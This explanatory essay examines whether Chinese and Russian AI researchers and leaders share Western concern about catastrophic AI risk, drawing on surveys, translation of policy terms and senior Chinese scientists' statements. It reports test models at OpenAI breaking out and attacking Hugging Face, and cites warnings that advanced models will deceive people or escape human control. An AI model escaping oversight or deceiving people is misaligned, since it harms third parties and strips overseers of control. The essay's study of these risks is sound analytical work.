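# Whether Chinese and Russian AI researchers and leaders see catastrophic AI risk as Western researchers do

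## The claim and how it can be tested

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to a society, whether people use it to cause that harm or the systems cause it themselves. Scientists and company heads in the United States, Canada and Britain have warned of this risk for years, and some of them now want to slow work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Opponents often argue that China and Russia do not understand the danger or do not care about it, so a Western slowdown would only give the lead to someone more reckless.

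In *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) lays out an argument he hears in four steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China will not; therefore America cannot. The conclusion depends on the third step, about China, and Thompson says people in the industry keep defending that step to him just after admitting that they are not experts on the country.

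Donald Trump gave the bluntest recent version of the claim in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) places the interview in the White House on the Friday after the November midterm elections. Asked whether America should accept the dangers of AI to beat China, Trump said he thought they were manageable and did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind. "And China has no guardrails, by the way," he added, as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Douthat objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump replied that whatever President Xi says there is law, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Trump had already told Fox News that Xi himself "is the guardrail", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reported.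 Other Republicans make the point more conventionally. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Russia hardly comes up in these exchanges because it has no frontier AI developer.

Taken literally, Trump's remark is wrong. The China analyst Kyle Chan explains in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that most new public-facing models in China must register with the government and pass a series of tests before release. Further rules require labels on AI-generated content and limit how humanlike a chatbot may be. A narrower version of the remark holds up better, because Chinese law does not yet require tests for catastrophic dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, according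 to a New York Times report summarised in 聯合新聞網's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑*. But whether rules exist is poor evidence about beliefs, since a government may regulate heavily out of fear for its own hold on power, or worry about a danger for years without legislating.

### Ignorance, rejection and racing

The complaint that rivals do not take AI risk seriously combines three claims, and evidence that refutes one does not refute the others.

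The ignorance claim is that Chinese and Russian researchers and leaders do not know the arguments for catastrophic AI risk. It is the easiest claim to check, because a single document can show that its writers know the arguments. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that China's cyberspace regulator published a framework in 2025 describing AI that gathers resources, copies itself and ends up "competing with humanity for control". The drafters had plainly encountered the argument. The framework does not show whether provincial officials, generals or working engineers have encountered it too.

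Rejection is the claim that Chinese and Russian researchers and leaders know the arguments and find them unconvincing. The evidence for it has to be the reasons people give, which vary. Chan says Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build better ones), but with less computing power and slower progress, they think it is a long way from outrunning human control. The writer jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the related impression that Chinese companies have come to expect AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but not yet AI that far exceeds them. Other doubts are political. The technology writer Afra Wang, in the New York Times report, asks how anyone would convince a party with so much control over society that a computer program is frightening. Sarah Sun, who founded an AI safety community in Shanghai, says in the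 same report that American warnings look like a pretext for containment when the people giving them also ask to keep advanced chips from China. Faster progress in Chinese laboratories might remove the doubt about timing, but would do little to remove the doubt about American motives.

The racing claim is that Chinese and Russian leaders accept the danger and press on regardless. A government's conduct and the terms it accepts or refuses in negotiation can establish this, but its statements hardly can, since a government that races has every reason to sound concerned. Hindustan Times' *China's Jensen Huang Caper*, an opinion column, retells a scenario by the security consultant Jeremie Harris in which a frightened Trump telephones Xi, who either does not believe in the threat or believes that China's position is the better one. Harris proposes the same remedy for both cases, an agreement that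 Washington enforces by outside monitoring and threats of reprisal. Yet evidence might move a leader who does not believe in the danger, whereas one who believes in it and races anyway needs assurance that the other side will stop too.

Racing is also not unique to China. Trump used the same reasoning about China when he told CBS that China would have the technology if America did not.

Many actual statements fit more than one of the three. At a Hong Kong forum in December 2026, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it because of "one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) takes the quotation from the South China Morning Post. Gao may think the danger is small, or he may think it is real but worth accepting.

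### Kinds of risk

Much confusion in this debate comes from mixing terms for the size of a harm with terms for its cause.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or lasting damage to a society. An example is a misapplied AI system that sets off a nuclear war, after which a society might still rebuild. This is the only AI scenario that the China scholar John Gittings ranks beside nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics (Gittings (2024), in *China's Perception of Existential Risk*). Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. Gittings notes that most definitions include more than extinction. The standard example is an AI system that improves itself until nobody can understand what it does, and then pursues goals that have no place for people.

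The terms "loss of control" and "misuse risk" classify AI risks by cause. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A small, temporary instance occurred in July 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI broke out and attacked Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. Chinese state media covered it widely, according to Chan. Misuse is harm that people do with the help of AI. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* reported that a team of programmers in California recently used AI to build a "worm" that could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. The team did not release it. If a criminal gang had used the worm, that would have been misuse, and misuse could be catastrophic if terrorists used AI to design a virus.

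These distinctions matter because a country may take one risk very seriously and barely think about another. Chan finds that Chinese policymakers worry mostly about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots giving forbidden answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, psychological dependence on chatbots, and social unrest. The Communist Party would no doubt regard its own fall as a catastrophe, but a rule against fake videos of Xi is not evidence that it worries about AI causing mass death.

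### Anquan and "controllable"

Translation adds another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", meaning protection from accidents, and "security", meaning protection from enemies. The regulator's framework usually appears in English as the AI Safety Governance Framework, but a cybersecurity standards body wrote it, and "AI Security Governance Framework" would be an equally faithful title. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP that China worries about "security" becoming a tool to restrict its technological development. If the quote said "safety" instead, he would appear to be complaining about AI safety campaigners, yet the same Chinese word would fit both complaints.

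"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls it a constant theme of Chinese AI policy and notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A reader who knows only the English debate will take it to mean that humans can switch the machine off. The official slogan "safe, reliable and controllable AI" can therefore be read in very different ways. In the table, a misaligned system is one whose goals differ from those its designers intended.

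| Subject | "Safe" | "Reliable" | "Controllable" | A rule that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems | Does not harm people through goals of its own | Behaves in new situations as it did in tests | People can correct it or shut it down | Tests for deception before release |
| Censorship | Does not threaten political stability | Keeps to official positions | The authorities decide what it may say | Filters on answers about Tiananmen Square |
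| Cybersecurity | Resists hackers | Keeps running under attack | No intruder can take it over | Security audits and prompt repairs |
| Foreign suppliers | Has no hidden back doors | No foreign government can cut off its parts | Chinese firms own the chips and the code | Preference for domestic products |

Readers can sometimes tell which row applies from the surrounding text, the body that issued it and the measures that body attached, but not from the slogan alone. The newer term *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is narrower, and Arcesati thinks Xi's use of it in 2026 probably refers to AI systems that run amok. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the concern about alignment as international safety researchers understand it, which is the problem of giving a system the goals its designers intended.

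### Whose opinion is the Western one?

The claim assumes a Western view from which China and Russia depart. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. Many Western researchers disagree with them. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's AI, has long dismissed fears of extinction and does not expect large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to reach human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is about as sceptical of the technology, yet he signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause and favours strict regulation. Gittings left AI out of his study of existential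 risk altogether, an omission that someone would surely have cited as proof of Chinese complacency if a Chinese academic had made it.

Western governments do not follow their own scientists. In September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, in a phone call before a conference audience, that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax". That same day, China's foreign ministry responded to calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering", and Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* noted the resemblance. Before the two presidents met that month, experts doubted that either would agree to slow down (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The European Union has meanwhile imposed legal duties on the makers of large models. Trump's position has also shifted. Less than two weeks after CBS broadcast his remark about China's missing guardrails, he said that he and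 Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

The choice of comparison can therefore decide the result. China looks complacent if Amodei is compared with Xi, but America does if Trump's "hoax" remark is compared with Xi's July warning about loss of control. A fair test compares researchers with researchers and leaders with leaders. Chan's contrast only partly meets that standard. He observes that neither China's political leaders nor its AI founders talk as Altman did in 2015, when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman is a proper comparison for the founders, but the counterpart for the politicians would be Trump.

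Even well-matched groups of Chinese and Western researchers may have observed different AI behaviour. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour than their Chinese counterparts because American systems are more advanced. She also thinks Chinese researchers don't have the same habit of assessing effects on society. If the gap in concern comes from the difference in systems, it should shrink as Chinese models catch up, but it might not if it comes from the difference in habits.

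### What words are worth

Stating concern requires little sacrifice, so indifferent actors can do it as readily as worried ones. An action that delays a product, uses up money or gives up an advantage is harder to fake. Suppose an actor gains *b* in reputation by appearing careful, loses *c* by taking the action, and places a value *v* on the reduction in danger. An indifferent actor, for whom *v* is zero, will act only if *c* is less than *b*, while a worried one will act as long as *c* is less than *b* + *v*. Only actions for which *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *v* distinguish the two, and the loss from making a speech is far below that range.

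Gittings makes the same distinction in his research on China's nuclear, climate and pandemic policy. He asks whether policy includes an awareness of existential risk and, "crucially", whether that awareness has changed anything. The answer is mixed on climate. No other leader says as much about his environmental views as Xi, and China has expanded renewable energy fast, but it still burns more coal than any other country.

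The test gave a poor result when applied to AI in 2025. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the safety commitments from the Seoul AI summit had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and the new China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. But the commentary also describes compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide, so the failure does not by itself set China apart. Inaction also does not prove indifference, because a company that trails its rivals and lacks chips faces a higher *c* than the leader does and may hold back from a step that it would take in the leader's place.

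Actions that involve a sacrifice can also have other motives. Media reports in 2026 suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run. If it did, China would lose influence and users. Arcesati cannot tell whether the idea comes from worry about alignment or about leaking know-how, and the restriction would serve both purposes.

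Censorship and state employment further weaken the verbal evidence, because they make both silence and agreement hard to interpret. The investor Kevin Xu told AFP that safety problems in China do not "get litigated or go viral in public", so a Western observer learns little from finding no public quarrel. State media have called the American slowdown proposals self-serving, and a Chinese scientist who publicly endorsed Amodei's essay would be contradicting them. Now that Xi has spoken of loss of control, an official or professor who repeats the phrase may believe it or may be following him. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America who attended the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, writes in DigiChina that officials and academics choose their words carefully on stage, and that companies then interpret those words and may profit from echoing them. Besides running his laboratory, Gao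 Wen sits on the national committee that advises on AI strategy, so outsiders cannot tell whether he is giving his own view or an official one.

The Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank, one of the country's main AI developers, and since 2022 Russian law has punished "discrediting" the armed forces, so an engineer who objects to a military use of AI takes a personal risk. American executives have interests too, as Chinese editorials often point out, but an employee can resign from Anthropic and publish a warning about existential danger, as one did in September 2026. Such dissent is much more dangerous in China and Russia, so when it occurs there it is stronger evidence of what the person believes. A warning from a scientist in either country deserves more weight than a dozen later ones in approved language if it came before the leadership took up the subject or if it contradicts the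 official line. An anonymous survey answer may also be worth more than a signed article.

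## Surveys of researchers, students and the public

Nobody appears to have published a representative anonymous survey of AI researchers in China or Russia, which would be the most direct way to learn whether they fear a catastrophe. Several international surveys include researchers who studied or work in China, and a few report their answers separately, but mostly on questions other than catastrophic risk. Russian researchers hardly appear in the published results. Other surveys cover Chinese students and the general public, who may think quite differently from the people building AI systems.

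### How much danger researchers see

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, in which 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted took part. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity (for example, human extinction).

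Later rounds added a more direct question about the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers are not forecasts of extinction alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 5% in the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The response rate fell to 10%, and 1,580 people remained after screening. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

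Other surveys that Grace and colleagues review show more divided opinion. In a 2022 forecasting study, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 0.38%. In a survey of computational linguists the same year, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers in other countries would therefore agree with a Chinese scientist who calls such fears overblown.

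An open-ended question gives a very different impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that asked people who had written AI preprints, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The response rate was 7.6% counting everyone who began the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people in the analysis were about 4% of those invited.

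The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put a 10% probability on disaster and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The 3.4% also excludes related answers that O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with the 3.4%, these come to at most 12%. Some who named malicious use may also have had engineered viruses in mind. The survey therefore shows that extinction is rarely an AI researcher's main worry, but it doesn't show that researchers dismiss it.

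Researchers' fear of catastrophe predicts little about the policies they prefer. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the median risk estimate doubled, but the share who would feel most hopeful about humanity's future if AI progress slowed barely changed, from 35% to 34%. In the 2024 round, just as many preferred faster progress. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers who considered human-level AI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Opposition to a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese researcher sees no danger, because many researchers elsewhere see the danger and oppose a slowdown too.

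Opinion may have moved since the incidents of summer 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written AI papers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping them. 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With 103 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and neither report breaks the answers down by country.

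### Researchers who studied or work in China

The 2016 survey found a large regional difference in when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America in 74. For China and the United States alone, the medians were 28 and 76 years. The gap varied by occupation. Both groups expected AI to be able to drive trucks in a little over ten years, but the Asian group expected it to do a retail salesperson's job in 10 years and the North American group in 20. For surgeons, the figures were 31 and 41 years. The Asian group expected the automation of all jobs in 104 years, and the North American group in 169.

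The pattern persisted in 2022 and 2023, but it was weaker. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. These results count against the idea that Chinese researchers are calm because they think powerful AI is far away. They may have changed their minds since, or the Chinese companies that now expect slow progress may differ from the academics who answer surveys. Expecting powerful AI soon also doesn't imply fearing it, since some people may welcome it.

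The most useful evidence on the danger itself comes from a test that Grace and colleagues ran to see whether the mix of people who responded had distorted their results. They checked whether personal characteristics were associated with beliefs about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and how it would turn out. Most characteristics made no statistically significant difference. They report that women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and that people who had studied in Asia expected an earlier arrival. They mention no regional difference in how good or bad people expected the outcome to be.

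That is some evidence that Asian-educated researchers are about as worried as the rest, but it is far from proof. "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea, and a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. The survey sampled people who publish at international conferences, so it left out engineers who never publish and researchers who write only in Chinese. People in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate.

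*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey that asked machine learning researchers to rate the importance of several governance problems out of 3. Respondents who had studied in China gave an average of 2.26 to preventing the risks of US–China competition in AI. Those who had studied in the United States gave 1.90, which was not significantly different, and those who had studied in Europe gave 1.59. The Chinese-educated respondents therefore did not regard the race between the two countries as trivial, though this question did not measure their views on extinction. The result is more relevant to the claim about racing than to the other two, but it is weak evidence even there, because the sample did not include the people who would decide whether China races.

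Where someone studied is also a poor guide to where they work now. A Tsinghua graduate at a laboratory in California counts as Asian in the AI Impacts figures and as American in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which asked for country of work. Grace and colleagues warned in their first report that many of their Asian respondents had left Asia. The graduate's answers are weak evidence of opinion in China's own laboratories, since he reads American news, has American colleagues and runs less risk by speaking freely.

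Country of work is therefore the better measure, and O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a fair number of researchers working in China. Of the 3,765 respondents who named a country, 8%, or about 300, worked there, compared with 25% in the United States and 11% in Britain. However, the paper does not report the answers from China separately, and it gives no figure for Russia. The questionnaire was only in English, so it favoured researchers with international ties.

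Specialists in AI risk are an even more Western group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which panellists answer in several rounds and can revise their judgements after seeing those of others. Of the 211 who gave their region, 91 were from North America, 76 from Europe and 17 from Asia. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* attributes the report to the MIT AI Risk Initiative and gives the study's main estimate as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless governments and companies add safeguards. Because so few panellists were from Asia, that estimate is in effect a Western and mostly academic judgement.

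If a proper survey found national differences in concern, familiarity with the arguments might explain some of them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Causation could run either way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. But if a survey found Chinese researchers less concerned than Americans, it would also need to measure how much they had read about AI risk, because their lower concern could reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than considered disagreement.

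Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has surveyed people in China on whether humans can and should develop "strong AI", roughly AI of human-level ability. This comes closer than most Chinese polls to measuring views on catastrophic risk, but whether people approve of developing strong AI doesn't show how dangerous they think it is.

### Students in Beijing

In 2024 Nick Corvino and a colleague at Peking University surveyed 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities. About 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85% wanted the government to regulate it. The students ranked AI last among possible existential threats to humanity. Sixty-one percent thought cooperation between the United States and China was necessary.

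The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks that educated Chinese people are relaxed about AI, because it shows the order of the risks but not their size. A student who sees a 10% risk from AI and higher risks from every other threat would rank AI last, and so would one who sees no risk from AI at all. Gittings, the China scholar whose study of existential risk left out AI, had a similar order of priorities.

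A survey of American students allows a rough comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 70% of American voters. So most of the Harvard students did not endorse this statement, which Altman, Amodei and many scientists signed in 2023. The questions are too different to show which group of students was more worried.

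Most researchers elsewhere also share the Chinese students' hope about AI's benefits. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still put a probability of at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Many of the Beijing students could well have expressed both views if asked both questions.

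The students' support for regulation is evidence that their generation does not want to press ahead regardless of the consequences, but it does not show which harms they wanted regulation to prevent. Some may have been thinking of job losses, surveillance or deepfakes.

### The general public

In public opinion polls, people in China are much more positive about the benefits of AI than people in the West. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos polls online, and it cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole. The question is also about consumer products, and people who like these can still fear catastrophic risks, such as the use of AI to design viruses.

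*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a smaller comparison, asked Chinese and German participants to rate the risk of imagined AI developments. The Chinese participants saw some risk in AI that surpasses human intelligence (a score of 40%, where negative scores mean low risk). All of them gave misuse by criminals the highest possible risk score, which suggests that few people rated each statement. The Germans gave one of their highest risk scores to AI that increases social justice. These results are too odd to support much beyond the point that the Chinese participants were not optimistic about every development.

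In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow it down, according to NDTV. In the same survey, 65% wanted American companies to pace their development if China would not agree to a common speed, so most were not persuaded that America cannot slow down alone. In a 2024 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the issue, more than half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI. Both results deserve some caution because advocacy groups can choose questions that suit their cause.

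Chinese public opinion is not a reliable guide to Chinese researchers' views, because researchers and the public in the same country can disagree widely. Portfolio describes a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of American AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Even if the Chinese public is much more hopeful than the American public, Chinese researchers might be more hopeful than their public, less hopeful or about the same.

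The available Russian polling covers the public. VCIOM, the state-owned pollster, has asked Russians whether they trust AI, which is different from asking whether they fear a catastrophe. A Russian who trusts a program to read his X-ray might still fear autonomous weapons.

### How wording and sampling change the answers

The main surveys differ in nearly everything that could affect a result.

| Survey | Answers collected | Sample and response rate | Question | Result | China and Russia |
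|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first round, in Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | 352 AI researchers, 21% | Probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | Median 5% | Chinese result on timing only |
| AI Impacts, third round, in Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% | Comparison by region of study |
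| AI Impacts, fourth round, in Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers after screening, 10% | Same as in 2023 | Median 10% | No result reported |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers, 7.6% | Greatest single worry about AI | 3.4% name existential risk | 8% work in China; no figure for Russia |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Is self-improving AI a major risk within five years? | 63.7% find it very or somewhat plausible | No result reported |
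| Corvino | 2024 | 1,028 Peking and Tsinghua students | Ranking of existential threats | AI last | All study in Beijing |
| Ipsos | 2024 | General public in many countries | Do AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks? | Yes: 83% in China, 39% in the US | Separate Chinese result |

Critics object most to the wording of the AI Impacts questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained that many of the questions took the view of people who already fear an AI apocalypse. One question does tell respondents to assume that machines will someday outperform humans at everything, which some researchers doubt. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey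 focuses on existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the series, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method look less robust than it is. Some evidence from the 2023 survey supports her. The invitations described the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress, which made it harder for people to choose to take part because of their opinions. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists cannot have made up most of the sample. Her team also gave different versions of the same question to random groups. Depending on the version, 41% to 51% saw more than a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, a noticeable difference but too small for the wording alone to account for the fear.

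Other changes of wording had much larger effects. Respondents to the 2023 survey were asked in two ways when machines would be able to do every task better than people. The combined answer for a 50% chance was 17 years when respondents estimated the number of years, and 34 years when they estimated probabilities for fixed dates. That 17-year difference is larger than the 11-year difference between Asian-educated respondents and the rest. In the 2022 forecasting study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question came with examples of unlikely events.

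Comparing answers across countries is risky unless the questions match exactly, and translation makes that harder. A Chinese questionnaire about AI *anquan* could draw answers about hackers, while an English one about AI safety draws answers about machines escaping human control. Even in English, "catastrophe" has no fixed threshold. In the Delphi study, it meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, according to NDTV, and a single severe hurricane can do that much financial damage. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek report on a Bloomberg article.

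Survey results depend as much on who answers as on what is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 40 to 60% before the discussion began, roughly ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. The AI Impacts surveys probably underrepresent the group that matters most, staff at the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. A survey of Chinese academics could similarly miss the engineers who build China's most capable models.

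A proper survey would be quite feasible in China. It would need to offer people who work there credible anonymity and ask them, in Chinese, questions that Western researchers have already answered. Distinguishing a group in which 41% see a substantial risk from one in which 51% do would require about 390 respondents in each group, by the usual statistical standards. At the response rate of the latest AI Impacts round, that means about 4,000 invitations in China. Russia's research community is much smaller, so it could be difficult to find that many suitable people to invite.

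## What Chinese scientists have said and signed

There is no proper survey of what Chinese AI researchers think about catastrophic risk, so the best evidence comes from the speeches, interviews and joint statements of senior figures. Several have warned of human extinction as plainly as any Western scientist. But they are a small group, and some of their colleagues think it is too early to discuss the subject or distrust the people who raise it.

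### Five senior scientists

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is the most outspoken. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He added that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, so it has a motive to pick out alarming remarks. But Zeng has said much the same to Chinese readers. In an interview with the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), he doubted that the usual way of teaching AI models values, training them on human feedback, would work on a superintelligence. He said humanity would do better to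 slow down a little and build safety properly than to rush into a danger from which it could never recover.

Zeng's remedy differs from what most Western alignment researchers propose. He thinks a superintelligence might be self-aware, and would like it to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism because he doesn't expect externally imposed rules to be enough. Someone who fears loss of control could object that people would be unable to correct a machine with its own morality. Zeng seems to want both a moral machine and human oversight, since his slides in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* also rule out giving up "meaningful and sufficient human control". He also wants an international body that can enforce rules.

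Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, worked in the United States until 2004 and made his name in the theory of computation, where researchers can often prove what an algorithm will do. In July 2025 he expressed concern that AI comes with no such theoretical guarantees and said that AGI was arriving faster than expected (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). According to MIRI, he has also warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". His remedy is international safety governance, and he expects people everywhere to live better if governments get it right.

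Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He has compared AI with nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the remark. Zhang described his fears more fully in July 2024 at a Shanghai forum hosted by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that documents and promotes AI safety work. According to Concordia's summary (Concordia AI, 2024), he listed loss of control, misuse, the dangers of AI in physical machines, and existential risks from AGI. He proposed stricter rules for riskier systems, ways to identify AI-generated content, red lines, better international channels, and spending 10% of AI research and development on safety.

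Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, worries more about institutions than about AI systems. At the same forum he said that developing AI conflicts with governing it, and that rapid progress and rivalry between countries make the conflict worse. He wanted more safety research, rules that governments can adapt quickly, self-regulation by industry and closer contact between technical experts. MIRI counts him among the Chinese scientists who have voiced concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. His support for the joint statements discussed below fits that description better than his talk does.

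Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds advanced models. In 2024 he warned of malicious use, harm to whole social systems and loss of control as AI approaches what he calls "SuperAI". He advocates a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other follows the diagonal. A year later he proposed a scale of five levels. At the fourth, an AI system would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou thinks it would need the ability to reflect on its own behaviour. Taken strictly, the law would require a laboratory to hold back its models whenever safety research fell behind. However, Zhou recommends international collaboration and a better balance of investment, and he has not called for a pause.

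### The man who briefed the Politburo

In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, on AI. Three months later he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he said that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". This is the recursive self-improvement argument, which many Western researchers find the most frightening. Zheng also warned that companies or countries that deploy AI quickly may gain a temporary strategic advantage but will probably lose human oversight.

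Very few scientists get to address the Politburo, so Zheng's Shanghai speech is evidence that China's leaders don't hear only from AI enthusiasts. It does not show that he gave them the same warning, since the party does not publish these lectures and AI safety took up only one slide in Shanghai. Concordia notes that he had not previously spoken in public about the dangers of frontier AI, so he may have taken up the subject because the leadership had shown an interest in it.

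Before the same conference, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the Canada-based Nobel laureate who left Google to warn about AI, met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. The official account reports that Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", but does not specify which dangers they discussed.

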